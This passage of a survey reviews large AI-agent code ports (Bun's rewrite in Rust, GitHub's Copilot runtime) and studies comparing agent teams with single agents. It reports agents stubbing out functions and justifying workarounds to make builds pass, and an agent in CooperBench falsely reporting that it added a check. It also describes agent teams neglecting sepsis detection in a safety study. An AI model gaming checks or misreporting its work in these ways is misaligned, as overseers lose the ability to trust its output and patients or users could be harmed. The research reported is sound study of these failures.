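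The faulty version compiled without errors because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library will later do with an address. The bug came from automatic cleanup, the feature that had made Rust attractive. A line-by-line translation can easily introduce this kind of error, since the Zig original had no automatic cleanup to interfere with libuv.

Sumner gives three such examples and says there were many more, but he doesn't report how many bugs the reviewers found, how many of their complaints were wrong or what a single reviewer would have missed. If each reviewer independently missed a fifth of the bugs, the two together would miss 4%. Two copies of the same model probably tend to miss the same bugs, so the second is likely to help less than that.

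### Agents that undid each other's work

The full translation went wrong after about two minutes. One agent ran git stash, a command that sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another ran the command that restores them, and an agent then ran a command that discards uncommitted changes. All the agents shared one working copy, so each of these commands also affected files that other agents were editing.

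Giving every agent its own worktree would have prevented this, but Bun's repository was too big for the disk to hold that many copies. Sumner had Claude change the instructions instead. Agents could no longer use git except to commit a specific file, and they couldn't run the Rust compiler or any other slow command. The work then went smoothly but too slowly, so Sumner divided it among 64 agents in teams of four, with 16 agents in each of four worktrees. At its fastest, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

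None of the translated code worked yet. The Zig compiler had treated Bun as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Many parts of the code had circular dependencies, which Rust doesn't allow between packages. Agents worked out where the code causing them should go, then moved it. Once the circular dependencies were gone, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

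The harness ran the compiler once for each package, saved the errors to a file and divided them among the teams. Agents did not run the compiler while making repairs, so they didn't slow each other down or react to another agent's half-finished change. Carlini's sixteen agents had all hit the same kernel bug, but here a single compiler run produced thousands of separate tasks.

When told to get all the packages to compile, some agents got rid of errors by replacing troublesome functions with empty stubs, and they wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject any workaround that needs a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the stubs and long comments stopped within a few hours. Some of the programs that ChatDev got to run may have relied on similar shortcuts.

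He handled most problems this way, correcting the instructions or the loop rather than the code. Across 1,448 files, a bad instruction can produce the same mistake hundreds of times, and correcting a few files by hand leaves the cause in place. But the approach requires someone to read enough of the output to notice the pattern, then work out which instruction is responsible.

### From the first start to passing tests

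Once the code compiled, the next goal was to make Bun print its version number, but it crashed immediately. Agents repaired one command after another until Bun could run tests, then worked through about 100 randomly chosen test files at a time.

The tests strained the machine. Some start around 10,000 processes, some write gigabytes to disk, and others use up every available network connection. Asking agents to be careful was not enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit the memory and processing power that tests could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner had also forgotten to pay for faster disk access on the rented server, and a single slow search could freeze all reading and writing for minutes. These failures had little to do with the quality of the model, but any of them could end an overnight run.

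Two days after the first full run on the continuous-integration servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Linux passed everything a day and a half later. Windows was the last of the six platforms to pass its full suite. Platforms that had passed sometimes failed again as the agents made further changes, but the final build, on 14 May, passed on all six. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the port, 11 days after starting.

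On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Passing the old tests is an imperfect measure of a good port, and sometimes the new program fails a test because it works better than the old one. One test passed only if Bun rejected a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. In such cases, someone has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

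### How much of the Bun port ran unattended

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and having Claude change the loops when he saw a problem. The port was therefore not unattended, even though agents made nearly every edit.

Sumner published the number of commits for each hour. About 24% of the 6,502 fell between midnight and 6 a.m. Pacific time, almost exactly what a process running evenly around the clock would produce. But 960 of those roughly 1,580 night-time commits came on 6 May alone, the day that accounts for well over half of all the commits. The hourly counts are compatible with long stretches of unsupervised work, but they don't show when Sumner was asleep or how long the loops could have run before someone had to step in. The git problem appeared within two minutes. If Sumner had gone to bed after starting that loop, he might have found very little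 usable code in the morning.

The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $15,000 a day, though Anthropic's employees don't have to pay for them (Willison, 2026). The figure covers only the work up to the merge, and Lockwood (2026) points out that it doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. Lockwood's total of nearly $800,000 by late July is a guess that assumes the work still cost $10,000 a day.

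### Mistakes that escaped the reviewers and the tests

By 8 July, when Sumner published his account, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. He explains four of them:

| Source of the mistake | In Zig | In the Rust port | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary work inside an assertion, a check that a condition is true | The work ran in every build | Release builds removed the check and the work with it | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
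| Text with an odd number of bytes | A helper function ignored the last byte | Its replacement stopped the program | Reading some text files crashed Bun |
| A placeholder that nobody replaced | File names stored in blocks of 2,048 | Blocks of 64 | The maximum fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which real projects exceeded |
| Colour markers in messages | Bun converted them before filling in the text | Bun converted them afterwards | The package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr" |

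The placeholder is the most worrying of these, because a comment in the code called the number a stand-in for a later phase. Sumner's rule had stopped agents from writing empty functions, but a working function with a temporary number in it got through. Ordinary tests would not have failed, because a small project would never have reached the limit.

Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines would be one for every 41,000 lines, a very low rate for so large a change. But the count is a minimum, because it includes only mistakes that someone had already noticed, and Sumner made it six weeks before the first stable release. Claude Code had run on the new Bun since 17 June, and Sumner says that start-up was about 10% faster on Linux but otherwise barely anyone noticed. This was a serious test in production, but it covered only one application, which probably never uses many of Bun's features.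 At least two of the four mistakes in the table affected developer tools that an application like Claude Code would have little reason to call.

The team kept looking for errors after the merge, completing 11 rounds of security review with Anthropic's software. It also ran a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs to make software fail, on Bun's parsers for various file formats. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzer had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

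### Andrew Kelley's objections

A day after Sumner's account, Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, published a long reply, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He had wanted some distance from Bun for years because he thought its code was careless, and he was glad to see it leave Zig. He also admitted that he hadn't thought the technology was good enough for such a port. He raises several objections, some stronger than others.

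The most important objection is about the tests. Bun's test suite had failed to catch the many bugs in the Zig version, so Kelley asked why anyone should trust it to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Part of the answer is that tests for a port only have to show that the new program behaves like the old one, including its old bugs. Bun's tests did this well enough for nearly everything to keep working. But they missed 19 differences, so Kelley was right that passing the suite couldn't prove the port correct.

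Two agents checked every change, so the port was "unreviewed" only if agents don't count as reviewers. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the Zig original, but he concentrated on whether the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and following the guides. No person read the whole port before it was merged, and it was written too fast for anyone to have done so.

Kelley also argued that Sumner gave Rust credit for unrelated improvements. Bun became 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks, and Sumner pointed to an optimisation that works across programming languages. According to Kelley, Zig had supported it for all of Bun's existence. The file sizes also support Kelley's point. On Linux, Bun shrank by 18 MB, but Sumner attributes only 6.8 MB of this to the initial rewrite, and even that largely to overuse of one Zig feature. Kelley thought this extra work had delayed the team's blog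 post. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Sumner was also reluctant to talk while US export controls made Fable unavailable.

Sumner wrote that Bun had already been fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley says the Bun team told Zig's developers that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both statements could be true if the fuzzing began after those conversations, which seem to have ended around the time of the acquisition. Kelley also noted that Sumner gave no compilation times. Zig's own compiler, which has about as much code as the Zig version of Bun, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small edit. A slower build would delay agents as well as people, since both wait for it whenever they test a change.

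Other critics have focused on how much of Rust's protection the port gained. Rust lets programmers mark code as unsafe, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. By Sumner's count, Bun had about 13,000 of these markers, covering 27,000 lines, or roughly 4% of the code. Most marked a single line that handled data from C or C++ libraries. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that someone will have to check or clean up all of them, and that this will take much longer than the translation. kiriz's *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* reports that the commit history shows a phase of the port devoted to wrapping more than 14,000 unsafe places. If the two counts measure the same thing, the number had fallen only slightly by July.

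Sumner's better evidence for the benefits is that the July version fixed 128 bugs that users could still reproduce in the last Zig release. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times in a single process, the old version ended up using 6.7 GB of memory and the new one about 0.6 GB. An earlier attempt to fix this memory leak in Zig had stalled because the team wasn't confident that the cleanup code was right.

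### Fourteen weeks from merge to release

Sumner announced a stable version, Bun 1.4, for 7 July, then missed that date and several later ones, as Piirainen documents in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The release came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Bun had not gone so long without a stable release since 2022.

The port can't have caused all of this delay, because the release also contained a lot of new work. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists over 2,900 fixed issues, several new features and 1,517 newly passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace. It reports that web servers used 13% to 48% less memory than with Bun 1.3. It attributes much of the saving to changes in how Bun allocates memory, so these figures don't measure the effect of Rust either.

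Agents had meanwhile taken over much of the ordinary development. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated contributor and 790 from Sumner, who said that most pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude". More than 5,000 pull requests were open. Lockwood had seen the automated contributor's open pull requests rise from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days of July. Agents were proposing changes faster than the project could accept them. A long queue makes important fixes harder to find, though open pull requests do not themselves harm users.

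The Rust version of Bun continued to receive regular updates. The October release, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed 166 issues. Bun's releases also had long lists of fixes before the port, so this number doesn't show how many of the issues the port introduced.

### GitHub's port in 128 pull requests

The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's command-line coding agent and the Copilot features of several Microsoft code editors. Stephen Toub led its port from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub describes the port as one that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. The new runtime has more than 800,000 lines of code.

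GitHub moved the Copilot runtime to Rust in stages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the code arrived in 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review, while releases continued. A standard interface called N-API made this possible by letting a TypeScript program call functions written in Rust. Developers can use it to replace one part of a program at a time and run the new part with the rest of the old code. If something breaks, the latest replacement is the likely cause.

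GitHub advertised the Copilot runtime port as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes Toub as saying that the port was "completed primarily by a single developer". Toub estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The agents used about $120,000 worth of tokens.

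Although people reviewed the new code, Jovanović says nobody read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 pull requests contained all of it, they averaged 6,250 lines each, and the reviewers would have had to read about 11,000 lines every working day. As with Bun, much of the confidence in the code had to come from tests and close review of selected parts.

It is unclear how long Copilot's agents worked without supervision. It is also unclear how many of their mistakes reached users, so we can't say whether the port was more reliable than Bun's, which had 19 regressions. But people at GitHub had 128 separate opportunities to stop a bad change, while Sumner merged more than a million added lines in a single decision.

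### Replacing everything at once or piece by piece

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Previous language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Duration of the port | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| How the code arrived | One merge | 128 pull requests |
| Model cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Stable releases | None for 14 weeks after the merge | Continued during the port |
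| Speed in the developers' own tests | 2% to 5% faster | 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process |

The difference in speed gains probably has more to do with the original languages than with the agents. Zig and Rust both compile to efficient machine code, whereas the old Copilot runtime ran on Node.js. Jovanović reports larger gains, from 6 to 21 times, when the new runtime runs inside the program that uses it, an option users have to turn on.

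The model costs were similar too, at about 21 cents per line of Rust for Bun and 15 cents for Copilot. Neither figure includes salaries, and the programs differ too much to compare the two methods by these costs.

Sumner's method looks about nine times as fast if only the port itself is timed, but that advantage disappears if the count runs until users had a stable version. Bun took 109 days from the start of the port to the release of version 1.4, and GitHub took about 101. Bun's release included much unrelated work, and Claude Code was using the new version after 45 days, so the port might have been ready for general release much earlier. Even so, the time saved in translation didn't lead to an equally early release.

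Porting all of Bun at once avoided the temporary connecting code and months of maintaining a half-converted program. But it also left the agents without a working program for several days, and nobody could run the tests until almost everything was in place. This was tolerable partly because the port took so little time. If a human team had needed a year, Bun would have been without a working Rust version for far longer, and the Zig version would have kept changing in the meantime.

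Other teams have tried both approaches. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft product whose developers moved its runtime from Python to Rust while it was in use. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* reports that Mike Krieger, who helps lead Anthropic's experimental products group, ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript in a weekend, using hundreds of agents and three rounds of adversarial review. The work had to pass eight checkpoints and then a final comparison of the old and new versions. Anthropic says its developers migrated ten packages in one month, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long, but does not say how many attempts they abandoned.

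## Agent teams compared with single agents in controlled tests

Large teams of agents produced Cursor's browser, Carlini's compiler and the Rust version of Bun, but nobody gave the same jobs to a single agent with the same budget. The budget matters because a team usually spends several times as much as one agent, and a single agent might also do better with that much to spend. Researchers have since made this comparison on smaller tasks.

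### The argument over multi-agent designs

In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes its two principles, which are that agents should share their full history instead of single messages, and that every action involves unstated decisions, which cause trouble when they conflict. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) gives Yan's example of a clone of the game Flappy Bird, in which one agent draws the background and another draws the bird. Each has to choose a style, and the styles may not match. Yan therefore preferred a single agent with access to every earlier decision.

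A day later, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents scored 90% higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. But *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) points out that Anthropic traced 80% of the variation in performance to the number of tokens used, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic also thought that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research tasks did.

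### Two agents changing the same function

Suppose an online shop has a function that returns an item's price in dollars, and it needs two changes, support for foreign currencies and a $5 discount for members. Reading the code takes 15 minutes, and each change takes another 45. A single agent reads the code once and finishes both changes in 105 minutes. If two agents make one change each, they each need 60 minutes, and one of them then takes another 10 minutes to merge the changes.

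Now suppose the first agent makes the function return cents to avoid rounding errors. The second agent's code, in a different file, still subtracts 5, so members get a discount of five cents. Git reports no conflict. If a test exposes the mistake, an agent might need an hour to trace and fix it.

| | Elapsed time | Total agent time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent makes both changes | 105 min | 105 min |
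| Two agents, changes fit together | 70 min | 130 min |
| Two agents, changes clash | 130 min | 190 min |
| Two agents spend 5 minutes agreeing on the function first, and the changes fit | 75 min | 140 min |

With these figures, two agents are faster on average if the chance of a clash is below 58%. They are never cheaper, because both have to read the same code. The risk of a clash also grows quickly with team size, because two agents form one pair that can clash and eight agents form 28. If each pair independently has a 5% chance of clashing, a team of eight has a 76% chance of at least one clash.

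Parallel work is more attractive when the parts are largely independent. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites Co-Coder, a system whose developers reported higher accuracy, lower cost and shorter completion times when few parts depended on code that another agent was writing.

### CooperBench: one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on overlapping work, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two compatible features that tend to require changes to the same code. Two agents each implement one feature in separate copies of the repository. They can message each other, but neither can see the other's code or feature description. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both.

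Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising that limit didn't help, so a shortage of actions doesn't explain the pairs' lower success rate.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly change the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed task, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use. Pairs that began with a plan had merge conflicts in 29% of tasks, compared with 52% for other pairs.

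Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed tasks to find the causes:

- In 42%, an agent had a wrong belief about its partner's work, even though the partner had described it. One agent learned that its partner would add a set of filters to a file, then wrote its own code as if the filters wouldn't be there.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had no way to look.
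- In 26%, communication failed. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to pass. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, the rates would have been about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, so the larger teams did worse than the extra features alone would explain.

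The problem persisted with a newer model. *Relic* (2026) reports that, on 47 of the tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 and an ordinary pair completed 13. A pair organised by Relic, the system the paper introduces, completed 28. Better organisation apparently made up for the loss, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that a pair is better than one agent.

CooperBench deliberately gives agents overlapping work, so its results probably overstate the loss from using a team on projects where a planner can separate the tasks. They are a good guide to what happens when the planner fails to separate them.

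### Five structures with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of small team, using six benchmarks and nine models. All five setups had the same tools, instructions and total step limit, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than the single agent. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

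| Structure | How the agents work | Bugs fixed in SWE-bench Verified | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 52.2% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately, with nobody checking the combined answers | 44.4% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents discuss the task with each other | 49.4% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns work and checks results | 50.6% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between workers | 51.1% | 5.1 |

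Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents could research company filings, news and operations separately. The centralised team answered 63.1% of the questions correctly and the single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 81%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent made one object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent making the object could have done both immediately.

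Results for bug fixing fell between these extremes, and every team did slightly worse than the single agent. Each model attempted only 20 bugs per structure, so the differences among the three best teams may be due to chance.

The amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the records of each run. The figure of 17 for independent agents doesn't mean they failed 17 times as often as the single agent. On the bug-fixing tasks, independent agents failed 55.6% of the time and the single agent 47.8%, a ratio of 1.16. The ranking still makes sense, because a coordinator can stop a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while independent agents pass their mistakes straight on. But the amplification figure by itself did not significantly predict performance.

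The single agent's success rate was a better predictor of whether a team would help. Once it exceeded about 45%, extra agents were unlikely to improve results. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, version published in 2026) reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 94% of configurations on two benchmarks, but describes it as a practical rule, not a universal principle. A low success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help. On command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, but the centralised team did 19% worse.

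### Whole programs and late-2026 models

Lyu, Yin and Zhang had agents build whole programs, because fixing a bug often means changing a few lines, which leaves little for a team to divide. A single agent did all the work in one condition and could start up to 20 helpers in the other. The 30 programs came from ProgramBench, where agents write a new version of an existing program. They can run the original and compare its output with their own, but they can't see the tests used to score them.

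| Model | Hidden tests passed, one agent | Hidden tests passed, team | Cost, one agent | Cost, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Lyu, Yin and Zhang calculated all costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices. Each agent stopped when it considered the program finished, so the results don't compare equal amounts of compute. When they compared scores at the same cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. After spending $3, for example, the single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 76% of the tests, while the team passed only 1% because it had hardly any working programs yet.

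The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same program differed by about 7 percentage points on average. More than half of the team's 4.7-point lead with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one program, on which the single agent scored 13% and the team 88%.

Teams saved time when the tests could check each part separately. In a second set of 30 tasks, agents wrote Python libraries from a specification. After five minutes, the team passed 47% of the tests and the single agent 17%. The team finished in 19 minutes and the single agent in 27, but the team cost 3.8 times as much. The team had no early lead on ProgramBench, where the tests run the complete program and none can pass until an agent has connected the modules.

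Teams helped more on hard programs, partly because they checked more. A single agent often stopped as soon as its own tests passed, even if they were too narrow. On a database tool called skeema, for instance, its tests never connected to a database. Lyu, Yin and Zhang added an instruction to the single agent's prompt to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the average score on 16 hard programs by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. A team raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Much of both average gains came from a few large improvements, and the median gain was 1.3 points with the instruction and 4.9 with the team.

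Results are mixed on whether teams help less with newer models. On the 16 hard programs, the team's average gain fell to 2.8 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agent worked much longer before stopping. But on the ten hard programs in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

In longer runs on three hard programs, Lyu, Yin and Zhang kept restarting the agents until the time budget ran out, with up to 20 hours for a single agent. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead on one program, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. They also had the single agent continue from its unfinished code with its context window cleared every three hours. In the first hour, this always worked better than continuing the old session. A new team starting from the same code did no better at equal cost than the agent with the cleared context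 window, so part of a team's advantage may come simply from starting agents with an empty context window.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports a clearer gain for teams at equal cost. With $300 and Claude Opus 5.5, a single agent made a calculation on an AMD graphics chip 1.65 times as fast, and a team made it 2.13 times as fast. Agents can try different ideas for such a task, and measuring the speed shows which ideas work.

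In another comparison, a team and a single agent had 20 hours to speed up software that runs a language model on Mac computers. Their results were close when each had spent $200. By the deadline, the single agent had spent no more than that, while the team had spent $509 and achieved a better result. This matters for an overnight run, where time may be more limited than money.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, and that larger teams were less efficient. Total token use grew with team size. Token counts don't measure whether the software was any better.

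### Safety problems outside every agent's task

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. The single agent and the team did not have equal budgets.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying under the cost limit.

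Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents had to weigh misinformation against the number of views when recommending news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how a team using the same model will behave.

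Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover the harm and less likely to fix it once they had. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have made the link between behaviours and outcomes look stronger. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

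Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Group chats helped only some models on the sepsis task. Having coders review each other's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams close to single agents or above them on both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where teams still trailed by 8 points. The safety lead helped mainly by restoring testing and repairs, while the specification seems to have made agents more cautious.

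A similar combination worked when agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's, and adding a safety specification raised it further. For most other models, the initial gap between teams and single agents was smaller. None of these tests measured ordinary software faults.

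### Cognition's later position

Cognition revised its advice in April 2026. Yan wrote that multi-agent systems now worked in a narrower class of designs, where several agents contribute ideas but only one writes code at a time. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the main example. One Devin agent writes a change, and another reviews it without seeing the first agent's history. The coding agent then decides which of the reviewer's reports to act on, because it knows what the user asked for. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and Cognition classes 58% of them as severe.

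This reverses part of the 2025 argument that agents should share their full history. Cognition now thinks a reviewer does better without that history, because a long history makes models less accurate and a reviewer that starts afresh may question decisions the first agent took for granted. The results for restarted agents in the tests by Lyu, Yin and Zhang are consistent with this. But Cognition's figures don't show how many bugs the original agent would have found if it had reread its code with an empty context window.

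Cognition's product also goes beyond the rule of one writer at a time, since a managing Devin can divide a large project among other Devins. Cognition says these work in parallel, each on its own machine. According to ZenML, Cognition still rejects networks of agents that negotiate freely, and it hasn't solved how an agent should pass on a discovery that affects the others' work. Cognition expects a solution to require models trained for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had likewise predicted that such training would replace elaborate prompts.

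## Repeated measurements of long software tasks, 2023 to 2026

Measuring whether agents have become more reliable over time requires giving successive models the same tasks, because projects such as a browser, a compiler and the port of Bun are too different to compare. METR does this with tasks that people have also attempted while being timed. In two newer benchmarks, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, agents try to rebuild existing programs. OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish its researchers' real assignments without help, and those results look much less impressive than METR's.

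### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each one was done correctly. METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for reward hacking before accepting the results.

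METR fits a curve to each model's results. It predicts the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, from the length t of the task:

odds = (h / t)ᵇ

The 50% time horizon is h, because the odds of success are even when t equals h. The exponent b determines how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points give a b of about 0.81. The curve predicts a 27% chance of success on an eight-hour task. It reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute, though METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

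On tasks that agents complete, they are usually several times as fast as people, so they can do in one night work that would take a person days. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

GPT-5 tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on Zeng and colleagues' chained tasks. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

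### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Working back from OpenAI's o3 at the seven-month rate puts the horizon at less than ten minutes in spring 2023, when AutoGPT ran on GPT-4. The later figures in the table come from tdo, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

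| Model | When | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Spring 2023 | Under 10 minutes, calculated from the trend | |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week | |

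The rise surprised even Cotra, who now works at METR and had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative.

The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for work left overnight. It rose 25%, from 20 minutes with o3 to 25 with GPT-5, while the 50% horizon rose 49%. The 50% horizon therefore went from 4.6 to 5.5 times the 80% horizon, so a newer model's 80% horizon can't simply be inferred from its 50% horizon. METR considers the long-term trends at the two levels very similar. But if both grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon stays several times shorter, and a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% is still unreliable on a full day's work.

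A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the growth between 2023 and 2025 was within this easy range, so each later doubling probably represents more progress.

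METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Models improved less at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Building an application from a short brief takes some of this judgment, because nobody has specified exactly what counts as a good result.

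### Why the longest estimates are uncertain

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. When a model completes nearly everything, a few failures on long tasks determine where the curve falls, and the upper end of the estimated range can move by days. This is why the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours.

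The human times are also less certain for long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the other 26. The longer tasks added in November helped METR measure strong models, but the human times for those tasks are again partly estimates, so the figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is rough.

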